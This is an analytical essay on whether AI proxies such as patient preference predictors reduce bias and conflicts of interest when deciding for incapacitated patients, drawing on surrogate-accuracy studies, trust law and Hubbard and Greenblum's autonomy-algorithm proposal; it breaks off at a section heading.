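# Delegating Moral and Personal Decisions to AI: Does a Machine Proxy Reduce Bias and Conflicts of Interest?

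## Deciding for another person: standards, bias and conflicts of interest

An AI proxy is an AI system that decides or acts in place of a person or group, called the principal, rather than only informing them. People might use one in quite different situations. Doctors treating an unconscious man might follow a model's prediction of whether he would accept a ventilator. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a model of this kind, trained on material about the individual patient, but as a support for the people who decide. An employee might let an AI agent fill in an expenses claim that leaves room for exaggeration. A town that suspects its officials of favouring their friends might have software choose the winner of a building contract.

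In each case, a program is attractive partly because it has no personal stake in the decision. The man's children may inherit his house, the employee would keep the difference, and the official may have a cousin in the building trade. Using a program may remove bias and conflicts of interest, or it may move them to whoever built or instructed it. This is a new form of an old problem. Judges, trustees and relatives at the bedside have long decided for other people, and philosophers and lawmakers have worked out in some detail what a good substitute has to be like. Medical ethics has gone furthest, because patients often cannot speak at all.

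### Substituted judgment and best interests

A competent adult may refuse treatment, even unwisely. Once a patient loses the capacity to decide, a surrogate, usually a close relative, must decide in the patient's place. Buchanan and Brock (1989), in *Deciding for Others*, gave the most influential account of how surrogates should decide. They separated the choice of the surrogate from the principles that should guide the surrogate's decision, and they ranked those principles in an order that Brock (1996) later restated in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*. If the patient left a valid advance directive (instructions written while still competent) that applies to the choice at hand, the surrogate follows it. Without one, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, deciding as the patient would have decided in the circumstances if competent. If nobody can tell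 what the patient would have decided, the surrogate applies the best-interests standard and does whatever best promotes the patient's overall interests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* bases substituted judgment on respect for autonomy. Doctors defer to patients who can choose, and when a patient no longer can, they can still defer indirectly by working out what the patient would have chosen. The best-interests standard rests on beneficence, the duty to do people good. Suppose a man always called hima fighter and said he would want every treatment whatever happened to him. A surrogate who asks what he would choose keeps the ventilator on, while one who asks what is good for a patient in that condition, weighing pain, comfort and the chance of recovery, may well turn it off. Substituted judgment takes priority, so the man's own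 view prevails, for the same reason it would have prevailed while he was awake.

The two standards differ less than they seem to. Courts use the best-interests standard when they know little about the patient, so they have mostly asked what a reasonable person would want. But on most theories of well-being, getting what they care about is a large part of what is good for a person. English law reflects this. *Can ‘Best Interests’ derail the trolley* explains that under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, whoever determines a person's best interests must consider that person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values. The judge Lady Hale has also told decision-makers to try to put themselves in the individual patient's place. Treating the standards as separate and ranking them is therefore closer to an American orthodoxy than to a universal rule.

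Still, the two standards cannot merge completely. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* explains that if a person's best interests were simply whatever the person would have preferred, the best-interests standard would be no different from substituted judgment. A machine's accurate prediction of what the person would choose therefore nearly settles the decision for a surrogate bound by substituted judgment, but it is only one of several considerations for a surrogate bound by best interests.

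### Where the standards fail

Most people leave no instructions, and even those who do need someone to interpret them. *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence* (Hubbard and Greenblum, 2020) quotes Buchanan and Brock's explanation that directives don't cover every contingency and aren't fully self-explanatory. A surrogate with no directive infers the patient's wishes from their religion, past decisions and casual remarks. When the evidence is too thin to support an inference, the surrogate should decide by the patient's best interests instead, but there is no clear threshold for when to switch. A wife who is sure she knows what her husband would say may be right, or she may be mistaking her own preferences for his, an error known as projection.

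Substituted judgment cannot be applied to a patient who never had capacity. An infant has made no autonomous choices from which a surrogate could extrapolate, so only the best-interests standard remains. That standard can still take account of what the particular patient values. A child too young to understand an operation may love dancing, and a surrogate who ignores that in favour of generic goods serves the child badly. But the surrogate should not treat the child's wishes as decisive, because a person who has never been competent may be unable to see that something she values would destroy everything else she values.

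Parents usually decide for such a child, and Buchanan and Brock argued that they should, because parents know most about the child's good and care most about it. *How should we decide how to treat the child* disputes the first reason, arguing that parents can know their child well without knowing what is best for the child. The same problem applies to any proxy that has a great deal of data about a person, because the data may show what she likes without showing what would be good for her.

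The hardest failures come when the patient's wishes have changed. Brock describes a man with moderate dementia who no longer recognises the people close to him. Years earlier, he said that he would want no life-sustaining treatment in such a state. Now he has pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, and his life seems pleasant to him. Substituted judgment points towards withholding the antibiotics, even though treatment would serve his present interests.

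The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sided with the earlier self. He distinguished experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, in having what one values come about. Experiential interests end when the enjoyment does, so there is no point in giving an adult the dolls she once loved. Critical interests can last even when their owner is no longer aware of them. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he has died. Dworkin thought that a person who has lost the capacity for autonomy keeps the critical interests she formed while she had it, and that these remain her most important interests.

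The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had taken the opposite side in 1986, before Dworkin's book. She argued that a decision made today can only affect the present and the future, so the surrogate should attend to the patient as they are now. She also raised a more radical doubt, that dementia may break the psychological continuity that makes someone the same person over time. The earlier wishes would then belong to somebody else and carry no more authority than a stranger's. In answer to this, Buchanan and Brock suggested that someone who turns into a being that is no longer a person keeps something like a property right over that successor, much as people keep a say over their own corpses. The analogy is strained because the successor, unlike a corpse, can feel.

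Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia article, holds that the capacity to value is enough to give a patient's present interests authority, and that the surrogate's job includes helping her act on them. A woman with Alzheimer's, for example, may be unable to plan her day and yet still care sincerely and consistently about her family. Jaworska's position seems easier to defend in the middle stages of the disease. A more recent paper, *Advance Directives*, tries to avoid the conflict between autonomy and beneficence by replacing both with a single principle, determining what is authentic to the person. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but builders of AI proxies have to take a side. Anyone who trains a model only on records from a patient's healthy years has in practice sided with Dworkin.

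### Bias and conflict of interest

All of this assumes that the surrogate is trying to get the answer right. But a surrogate may be biased or have a conflict of interest, and people who recommend machines as impartial often treat these two problems as one.

A bias is a systematic error that pushes judgments in one direction, whether or not anyone gains from it. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or advancement, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. On this definition, the conflict exists even if the secondary interest never sways anyone.

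Bias and conflicts of interest can occur separately when one person decides for another. Suppose a father is on a ventilator, and his daughter asks the doctors to turn it off because she dreads hospitals and wrongly assumes that he does too. Her decision is biased, but she has no conflict of interest because she gains nothing from his death. Now suppose instead that the father had told his son many times that he would never want to live on a machine. The son accurately reports his father's wishes and asks the doctors to turn off the ventilator. He has shown no bias, even though he has a conflict of interest because he will inherit the house.

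American law treats bias and conflicts of interest as separate grounds for disqualifying a judge. Under the U.S. Code's *Oaths of justices and judges*, federal judges swear to administer justice "without respect to persons", and the Code also lists the circumstances in which they must withdraw. One is a personal bias or prejudice concerning a party. Another is a financial interest in the case or in a party, "however small", even if it belongs to the judge's spouse or minor child. *Judicial Disqualification*, a law review note, recounts an antitrust case against cement companies in which a judge had to step down because an immediate family member had a financial interest, and no one needed to show that the judge had favored either side.

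In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), Rodwin defines a conflict of interest narrowly, as a situation in which someone with an obligation to serve a party or perform a role also has incentives or conflicting loyalties that encourage a breach. He traces the concept to fiduciary law, which governs people to whom others entrust power or property. He argues against extending the term to strong opinions and intellectual commitments, as some writers would. If every possible source of bias counted as a conflict of interest, he warns, the concept would become vague and efforts to control real conflicts would dissipate.

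Rodwin's narrower usage is more helpful here because a mistake and a personal stake need different remedies. Better information can correct the daughter's mistake, but it doesn't remove a surrogate's stake in the decision. A self-interested surrogate who knows the patient well can more easily make a selfish choice sound like the patient's own.

The National Academies' committee gave several reasons why institutions should consider deciders' circumstances as well as what they actually do. Outsiders can seldom infer a motive from a long series of small judgments, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Deciders may be influenced without being aware of it. The people a decision affects often cannot assess its quality, or can do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with good reasons on either side.

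Some of these reasons are weaker for software. An auditor can test one model for bias on thousands of invented cases, which nobody can do with a judge or a relative. Such a test may well uncover bias, but it doesn't show whether the company that maintains the model has a stake in the outcome, and the company can change the model soon after the audit.

### Epistemic advantage and fidelity

Hubbard and Greenblum reduce the usual case for letting relatives decide for another person to two criteria, epistemic advantage and fidelity. Epistemic advantage means knowing better than others what the person would choose. Fidelity means acting on that person's preferences rather than on one's own or a third party's. These criteria closely match Buchanan and Brock's description of parents as most knowledgeable and most concerned. Hubbard and Greenblum argue that an algorithm would meet both criteria better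 than a family does.

A surrogate can easily meet one criterion and fail the other. A man's estranged wife may be able to predict his every choice but not want to honour any of them, while a devoted new friend may want to honour his choices but be unable to predict them. Projection damages both at once, because the surrogate sincerely means to follow the patient's preferences but ends up following her own.

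Epistemic advantage is comparative. Brock conceded that relatives often guess wrongly, but he still favoured them because nobody had shown that a doctor or a court-appointed guardian guessed better. That argument is open to revision if a better guesser is found. Fidelity, which in a human surrogate is a matter of motive, is harder to carry over to a machine. A program with no selfish motives can still act on the preferences of a third party who set its objective, so the absence of selfish motives does not establish fidelity, though people tend to suppose it does.

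Brock gave six grounds for a family's authority, of which knowledge and concern were only one. A family member may have legal standing under a procedure that democratic institutions set up. The patient may have chosen that person. Relatives usually know the patient best and care most. They are also, after the patient, the people most affected by the decision. Fairness may require weighing the burdens they carry, as when a daughter gives up her own life to nurse a parent with dementia at home. Finally, families make decisions as a unit and help shape who their members are. Brock retells the story of a husband who named a cousin, a lawyer, as his proxy because of her training. His wife of thirty-five years felt rejected, however sound his reasoning.

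On the last three grounds, a relative gets a say partly because she has a stake in the outcome. So Brock declined to disqualify relatives merely for having conflicting interests, but he thought a surrogate should lose the role for failing to give due weight to the patient's needs. This is much more lenient than the rule for judges, which makes sense because one judge can usually replace another with little harm to the parties, while a stranger who replaces a wife lacks most of what qualified her.

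### How institutions keep an interest out

Long before anyone proposed an AI proxy, institutions had several ways of dealing with a decision-maker who has a stake in the outcome. The most drastic is recusal, in which a judge withdraws from a case. The U.S. Code requires judges to keep themselves informed about their own finances and make a reasonable effort to learn about those of a spouse and minor children. The parties cannot waive the specific grounds for recusal listed in the Code, which include financial interest. If the only ground is that someone might reasonably question the judge's impartiality, the parties can waive it after the judge fully discloses the reason on the record. A judge who discovers a financial interest in a party after putting substantial time into a case may sometimes sell the holding and stay on the case.

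Disclosure with consent is a milder remedy. As Rodwin explains, a fiduciary who reveals a conflict lets the other party leave, insist that the conflict end, or take precautions. The law allows some conflicted arrangements to continue on this basis when they are valuable and the other party can protect itself. For example, a company may do business with one of its directors if an independent board knows of the conflict, approves the transaction and finds it fair. This works only if the principal can understand the disclosure and act on it. An unconscious patient can do neither, and a busy person who clicks through a page of terms may do little of either.

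Trust law puts the burden on the trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. In West Virginia, which has enacted the model Uniform Trust Code, the legislature's *Duty of loyalty* requires a trustee to administer the trust solely in the interests of the beneficiaries. If the trustee buys trust property for himself, or makes a deal affected by a conflict between his duty and his personal interests, a beneficiary can have the transaction undone unless an exception applies, for instance because the terms of the trust authorised it or a court approved it.

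The closest human precedent for an AI proxy is the blind trust, because it too lets a competent person hand over a decision to avoid being tempted by personal gain. A United States senator may own shares in an industry that the senator's committee oversees. Under the rules in the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Qualified Blind Trusts* (2025), the senator can transfer the shares to a trustee, who manages them without the senator's knowledge or direction. The trustee may not be the senator's relative, employee or business partner, or the senator's former investment adviser, accountant or lawyer. The senator may tell the trustee in writing whether to favour income or long-term growth, but not how to construct the portfolio.

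A senator's blind trust becomes blind only gradually, because the senator knows what went into it. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics therefore treats each original holding as a potential conflict until the trustee has sold it or its value has dropped below $1,000. The trustee reports those sales but keeps new purchases secret.

These arrangements work only if the substitute, or whoever approves the deal, is independent of the interest that the arrangement is meant to exclude. Handing a case from one judge to another achieves nothing if the second owns the same shares. Approval by a board of the director's friends does not remove the conflict in the director's contract, and a blind trust run by the senator's brother would not really be blind. Independence here means independence from a particular interest. A bank may be entirely independent of a senator and still have an interest in its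 own fees, which is one reason its duties as a trustee continue after its appointment.

An AI proxy therefore needs the same scrutiny as a human trustee, and three questions cover most of it.

The interest that could distort a decision varies from case to case, and a proxy can be free of one such interest but fully exposed to another. For the unconscious man, it may be the interest of his heirs or of a hospital short of beds. For the building contract, it is the officials' interest. The expenses claim is unusual because the interest is the principal's own, so serving the principal faithfully conflicts with keeping the principal's interest out of the decision.

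The Senate's rules let the owner of the shares state a general aim but not pick investments. They allow specific instructions only in narrow cases, such as an order to sell an original holding that conflicts with duties the senator has since taken on. This caution is sensible because a detailed instruction can reintroduce the interest the proxy was meant to exclude. An employee who tells an agent to get as much money back as possible has not kept self-interest out of the decision. Officials who write the scoring criteria for a contract can favour a friend's firm without changing the software that applies the criteria.

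The provider, the company or agency that builds or runs the proxy, chooses the data and the objective, and someone usually pays it. If a hospital buys a prediction model from a firm that markets it as a way to shorten stays in intensive care, the patient's heirs may no longer influence the decision, but the hospital's budget may influence it a good deal. The family would have no easy way of finding out.

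## Relatives who decide for an unconscious patient, and the argument for replacing them

Brock granted that relatives often guess a patient's wishes wrongly, and researchers have measured how often. In the usual study, a patient who can still speak answers questions about an imagined illness, and the surrogate separately predicts the answers. In one study, patients imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma on a breathing machine and that, after a few months, their doctor thought recovery unlikely. They then said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

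### How often relatives guess right

David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). They searched two medical databases and the reference lists of published papers, and found 16 studies with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Across 19,526 paired answers, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had picked did no better than next of kin, and pairs who had already discussed treatment did no better than pairs who had not. Doctors seem to do worse still, according to several studies that Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) cite in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*

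Later work has found a similar figure. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies of people with dementia and the relatives who might decide for them. The median accuracy was 71%, and about half the studies fell between 64% and 75%. This only weakly confirms the earlier figure, because the review covers only dementia and several of its studies date from years the 2006 review had already searched. Five of its articles linked planning or discussion to better guesses, which casts some doubt on the finding that talking makes no difference. Researchers still cite the older studies partly because large-scale work remains limited, as Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) note in *I Wish I Knew*.

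All these studies compare the surrogate's answers with what a patient said about a hypothetical illness, since nobody can ask an unconscious patient what they want. A summary of research from the American Bar Foundation (2014) likens the method to the TV quiz *The Newlywed Game* and criticizes it for assuming that patients have knowable preferences and surrogates have adequate information. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates making real decisions are less than 68% accurate, because they have to absorb medical facts while grieving.

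### Projection, and how often it works

Many of the wrong guesses match what the surrogate wants for the patient. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, studied pairs in which the surrogate of a seriously ill patient had guessed wrongly. The guess matched the surrogate's own wish for the patient in 62.5% of 144 pairs on whether doctors should attempt resuscitation, and in 88.4% of 294 pairs on whether to extend life or relieve pain. The 88.4% is strong evidence that surrogates project their wishes onto patients. The 62.5% is weaker evidence, because each question had only two answers, so about half the wrong guesses would match even if the surrogates' wishes were random.

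*Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2007) also found projection, using a survey of 2,750 married couples in their mid-sixties. Nearly all were white and had at least a high school education. Spouses were wrong about their partner's treatment preferences 13% of the time for an illness that left the patient cognitively impaired and 26% of the time for one that caused constant severe pain. Their guesses reflected their own preferences as well as their partner's. The pattern was similar for husbands and wives, for spouses with and without legal authority to decide, and for couples who had and had not discussed the matter.

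Projecting can still be a sensible way to guess. Couples married for forty years may well agree about ventilators, and if they do, a wife's own preference is evidence about her husband's. The more closely their preferences are correlated, the stronger that evidence is.

Suppose 70% of people would refuse a certain treatment, and surrogates report what they would want for themselves. If surrogates' preferences are unrelated to their patients', they will be right 58% of the time, because both would refuse in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and both would accept in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). A stranger who always guessed "refuse" would be right 70% of the time.

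Now let the preferences of surrogate and patient have a correlation *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always agree. If a share *p* of both groups would refuse, the projecting surrogate is right with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² + 2*rp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.7, this comes to 58% plus 42% times *r*. If the correlation is 0.5, the surrogate reaches 79%, compared with 70% for the stranger. The two are equally accurate when *r* is 1 − 1/(2*p*), or about 0.29 here. A shared religion or a long marriage could plausibly produce a correlation that high, while an estranged brother might fall short of it.

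| Share who would refuse | Projecting surrogate, unrelated preferences | Always guessing "refuse" | Correlation needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 0.44 |

The bottom row shows why high accuracy in a study doesn't prove that surrogates know what patients want. When nearly everyone wants the same thing, a surrogate can be right more than 80% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. Among the 667 Swiss adults whom Meier and colleagues studied, 81.3% correctly said whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment after losing capacity with little hope of regaining it. But 94.6% of the participants would forgo it, so guessing that everyone would do so would have been more accurate. Part of the shortfall comes from people who said they didn't know, and only 8.4% gave a wrong answer.

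A study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, found that surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients would have accepted it, so always guessing "accept" would have been 97.5% accurate. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. The study also reported a kappa of 0.18, on a scale where 0 means two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly.

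Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule on scenarios from the earlier studies. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't, so the rule predicted that every patient would want the same. It was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were no more accurate on average, at 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because the scenarios that suited the comparison were easier.

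However, equally accurate methods can make very different mistakes. Among 100 patients in the 70% example, surrogates who project preferences unrelated to the patients' make 42 mistakes, of which 21 deny patients treatment they wanted and 21 impose treatment they would have refused. Always guessing "refuse" produces only 30 mistakes, but all of them deny treatment to patients who wanted it. The blanket rule is both more accurate and more biased. Relatives whose preferences correlate with the patients' at 0.5 would correctly identify 65% of the patients who wanted treatment, while the blanket rule would identify none. To predict patients' choices well, an AI model would have to identify that minority.

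### What relatives do with their guess

Surrogates don't always choose what they predict the patient would choose. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, recruited 153 people in Britain who had romantic partners. Each imagined a life-threatening illness and a burdensome treatment whose chance of success ranged from 90% to 10%. The patient would die without the treatment, and would end up bedbound or unaware if it failed. The participants chose for themselves, predicted what their partner would choose, and chose on their partner's behalf.

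Participants expected their partners to choose much as they would themselves. But when deciding for their partners, they accepted treatment at odds about five percentage points worse than they thought their partners would accept. The gap is small and comes from an online exercise, but it measures how far participants departed from what they believed their partners wanted, rather than how well they knew those wishes. They leaned towards keeping their partners alive.

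Ideas about what makes a life worth living can have the opposite effect. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* in which Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues tested this. Nearly 6,000 people read two short fictional vignettes, one about a patient with dementia and one about a patient without it. Both patients were 85, had already needed help with daily life, and were now unconscious with a sudden, severe illness. The researchers randomly varied the patient's sex, the surrogate's relationship to the patient, the treatment in question, and whether the patient had left an advance directive.

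Respondents endorsed life-sustaining treatment for 21.5% of the patients with dementia and 39.8% of those without. Respondents who would want such treatment for themselves recommended it more often. An earlier vignette study by Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, found that respondents tended to rely on their own preferences when the patient's wishes were unclear.

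The difference between 21.5% and 39.8% may reflect a fair guess by respondents, since many people would want less treatment if they had dementia. The result for patients whose directive asked for life-sustaining treatment is more troubling. Respondents were still 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia, about the same as the overall gap. Under substituted judgment, respondents should have followed the written request, whatever they thought of life with dementia. None of them stood to gain anything, so this looks like bias without a conflict of interest.

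Vignettes can isolate the effect of a single word like "dementia", but they cannot show how a daughter would decide about her own mother. The respondents had no shared history with the patient and would not have to live with the decision. The vignettes also left out the patient's chance of survival, the severity of the dementia and the patient's previous quality of life, so respondents had to guess them. When the patient had left no instructions, there was no true preference to compare the answers with, because the patient was invented.

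HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* describes a 2011 review by Wendler and Annette Rid of 40 studies, 29 of them qualitative, covering 2,854 surrogates. At least a third of the surrogates suffered stress, guilt or doubt about whether they had decided rightly, sometimes for years. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* adds that nine of the studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped. Knowing what the patient wanted was the most common source of relief. The distress is a reason to help relatives, whether or not it makes them less accurate at guessing what the patient would want.

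None of this work measures the effect of money. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong told Stacey Kusterbeck, who writes about medical ethics, that inheritance and medical bills can lead surrogates to let patients die who would have wanted to live, and that love can lead others to keep patients alive who would have wanted to die. Both claims are plausible, but he offered no figures. The scenario studies could not supply any because their patients were hypothetical, so no one stood to inherit from them or had spent years nursing them. The matches that Marks and Arkes found between guesses and wishes also don't show whether the wishes came from affection, religious belief or debt.

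Courts also have trouble telling these motives apart. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope (2010) describes cases from 2008 and 2009 in which American courts replaced surrogates who demanded inappropriately aggressive treatment. To have a surrogate replaced, a hospital needs evidence that the decision contradicts the patient's instructions, known preferences and best interests, and it often has none. For example, a son facing years of nursing-home fees might report that his father never wanted to be a burden. If the father wrote nothing down, the hospital has little means of finding out whether the son is being honest or acting in his own interest.

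### An algorithm with sole authority

Given this record, Hubbard and Greenblum propose taking the decision away from the family and giving it to an "autonomy algorithm", a term they borrow from Camillo Lamanna and Lauren Byrne. The program would estimate a patient's choice from health records, demographic data, medical research and social media. It would have sole authority to decide for patients who had once been competent but had appointed no proxy and left no directive about treatment, if their data revealed enough about their values. Patients could opt out in advance. This default could apply to a great many people. Wendler told Kusterbeck that only about 20% have designated a surrogate.

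Hubbard and Greenblum base the argument on their two criteria for a surrogate, epistemic advantage and fidelity. They expect the algorithm to do better than relatives on both, and conclude that everyone else should defer to it.

On surrogates' knowledge, they cite the 68% figure and the studies in which surrogates did no better than a guess based on what most people want. They also cite an experiment in which a program predicted people's personalities from their Facebook likes. It needed 70 likes to outperform a friend, 150 to outperform a family member and 300 to outperform a spouse. Personality has some connection with treatment preferences. In one study of men with prostate cancer, the more agreeable men had a weaker preference for life support.

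The inference from Facebook likes to treatment preferences is indirect. A program may judge a man's agreeableness better than his wife does and still be worse at predicting what he would say about dialysis, because agreeableness only loosely predicts the answer and she may have heard him give it. Hubbard and Greenblum admit that this part of their case is speculative. It is still a reasonable bet, because a program would not have to be very good to beat the relatives' 68% accuracy.

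### From free of stress to faithful

Drawing on Pope, Hubbard and Greenblum write that human surrogates frequently misunderstand the patient's condition, that many have diagnosable stress, depression or anxiety, and that surrogates often have difficulty separating their own preferences from the patient's. An algorithm has none of these weaknesses, so Hubbard and Greenblum think it would more reliably decide as the patient would have wanted.

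This list of threats to fidelity oddly omits the heir who knows what the patient wanted and asks for something else. A sister who misunderstands a prognosis lacks information, and a brother who sincerely mistakes his own wishes for the patient's is trying to be loyal. Both failings make surrogates guess badly, but the algorithm's accuracy at guessing is already part of the argument for using it.

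The experiment by Batteux and colleagues would have been better evidence for replacing relatives. Participants accepted more treatment for their partners than they thought their partners would accept. A program that acted on its best estimate of the patient's wishes would not add this extra treatment. A relative might ask for another week on the ventilator out of dread of the patient's death, but that dread would not affect the program's choice. So the algorithm does avoid one real cause of departures from the patient's wishes, and probably the influence of an heir's greed as well.

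Replacing relatives with an algorithm can introduce a different conflict of interest. The algorithm that Lamanna and Byrne describe produces a confidence estimate, and somebody has to decide how to act on it. Suppose it estimates a 55% chance that a woman would want to stay on a ventilator. If the hospital continues treatment whenever the estimate exceeds 50%, she stays on it. If the hospital requires 60%, doctors turn it off, even if the estimate is accurate. A hospital short of beds gains from a higher threshold, while one that earns money from each day of intensive care gains from a lower one. A badly chosen threshold can also harm more patients than a greedy relative can, because it affects everyone whose estimate falls near it.

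Hubbard and Greenblum recognise part of this danger. They call it a serious concern that for-profit institutions might nudge the algorithm towards expensive treatments that patients would not want. They want regulators to oversee developers, an independent board to audit the algorithm for bias, and enough transparency for relatives to ask how it reached its recommendation. They would give it sole authority only under regulatory oversight. These precautions are sensible, but they change the argument. If the algorithm turns out to be faithful, that will be largely because people supervise its provider, and only slightly because it is free from stress and projection.

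*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom liked the idea of a program that predicts patients' preferences. But they feared that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care, or that it might be biased against minority groups. They also thought that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions get made.

### The family's claim

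Drawing on Buchanan and Brock's theory, one could object that relatives know and care about the patient, and that outsiders who override a family damage intimate relationships, in which everyone has a strong interest. Hubbard and Greenblum accept that relatives usually know and care more than other people do. They reply that the comparison now includes the algorithm, and that a family's claim to decide because it knows best no longer holds once there is a better source of that knowledge.

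The argument for relatives based on the value of intimate relationships is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on how well they guess the patient's wishes. Hubbard and Greenblum think the gain in respecting the patient's autonomy substantially outweighs the loss to the family. They point out that families have given up control before. The state now requires children to learn basic mathematics, and women have the primary say over their own pregnancies, yet few people think family life has suffered unduly.

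They also argue from parity that if protecting family relationships were reason enough to override the algorithm's decision, it would be reason enough to override the patient's own decision whenever that harmed the family. Since nobody accepts overriding a competent patient for this reason, they think nobody should accept overriding the algorithm for it either.

This argument treats a prediction as though it were a choice. A competent man who refuses a ventilator has made a choice, but if a program estimates a 75% chance that he would refuse, there is a one in four chance that he would have wanted it. A person can consistently hold that family ties must give way to his refusal but need not give way to the estimate. Hubbard and Greenblum would still need to show that the estimate has the same authority as the choice. Whether an accurate prediction gives a machine the authority to decide is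 a separate dispute.

Their argument is also weaker for anyone who doubts that surrogates should choose what the patient would have chosen. Five of the 26 surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* said they would not use a predictor, because they had decided by the patient's best interests. Brock's other grounds for family authority, such as fairness to a daughter who will nurse the patient at home, don't depend on prediction either. Under strict substituted judgment, the daughter's burden of care matters only as far as it would have mattered to the patient.

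Hubbard and Greenblum would first use the algorithm alongside relatives in shared decisions. They would let it decide by default only after clinical trials and once the public trusted it. Even then, relatives who disagreed with it could present evidence for their view. Wendler described a milder arrangement to Kusterbeck. A doctor would tell the surrogate, for example, that the program predicts the patient would refuse dialysis, and that the team plans to follow the prediction unless the surrogate has reason to think otherwise. A surrogate who had spoken with the patient and felt confident could still direct treatment, and one who was unsure would no longer feel wholly responsible.

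The two arrangements differ when a relative has a firm conviction but no evidence for it. If doctors accept conviction alone, projection can again distort the decision. More than 80% of the Swiss participants in Meier and colleagues' survey thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well, and 27.3% of all participants were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation. If doctors demand proof, the program's answer will override a wife's correct memory of what her husband said over dinner ten years ago, because nobody wrote it down.

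## AI models that predict what a patient would choose

Whether a program's prediction should override a wife's memory of what the patient wanted depends partly on how accurate each is. When Hubbard and Greenblum argued for giving an algorithm sole authority, nobody had built one. Researchers have since built early versions, and the designs differ mainly in the evidence they use. A patient preference predictor (PPP) uses the choices of people who resemble the patient. A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) uses material about the patient, such as emails and medical records. P4-DT, a newer version of the P4, uses answers the patient gives in advance to questions about medical dilemmas.

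### Predicting from people like the patient

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, explained how to build a patient preference predictor (PPP). The first step is to survey a representative sample of adults in a country or region, who each answer 110 to 130 questions. Most questions are about the respondents, including their age, education, religion, health and fear of death. A few ask about general goals, such as whether doctors should prolong life even if its quality suffers. The rest ask what respondents would want in 10 to 20 imagined situations in which they could no longer make decisions.

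Each situation specifies how impaired the patient already is, how burdensome and risky the treatment would be, what conditions it might leave the patient in, and how likely and how long-lasting each condition would be. For example, an unconscious patient might face gruelling treatment with a good chance of returning to good health, a low chance of spending 6 to 12 months in poor condition, and a slight chance of death. The alternative is palliative care and death. Rid and Wendler describe treatments by their burdens and outcomes because these strongly influence what people want. They add separate questions for treatments that some people refuse whatever the outcome, such as blood products.

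Statisticians then estimate how respondents' characteristics correlate with their answers. Rid and Wendler imagine a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. Her doctor would enter these facts, and the model would estimate how likely she is to want treatment. Rid and Wendler would use the model only when nobody knows what she would want and it is unclear which treatment would be best for her.

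Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe the options Rid and Wendler considered for how much weight to give the prediction. It could simply inform the discussion between doctors and relatives. It could also be a weak default, which holds unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default, which holds unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

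A PPP is worth building only if a patient's characteristics predict their choices better than the average person's preference does. In 2014 the evidence was mixed. Many studies had linked characteristics such as age, sex and race to treatment preferences. But in a study of 401 people, the average preference predicted patients' choices as well as their chosen surrogates did, and adding age, education and other characteristics didn't improve the prediction. Rid and Wendler attributed this to the sample, in which everyone was over 65, about 90% were white and about 70% were Protestant. That explanation is plausible, but the PPP's advantage over relatives was still a hypothesis.

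A PPP can also reintroduce projection, because hospitals would get much of their information about the patient from relatives. A devout son, for example, may describe his father as more devout than he was. Rid and Wendler therefore see an advantage in facts that a hospital can check, such as age and sex. Those facts are harder to distort, but they do little to distinguish one 70-year-old man from another.

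### The Swiss test

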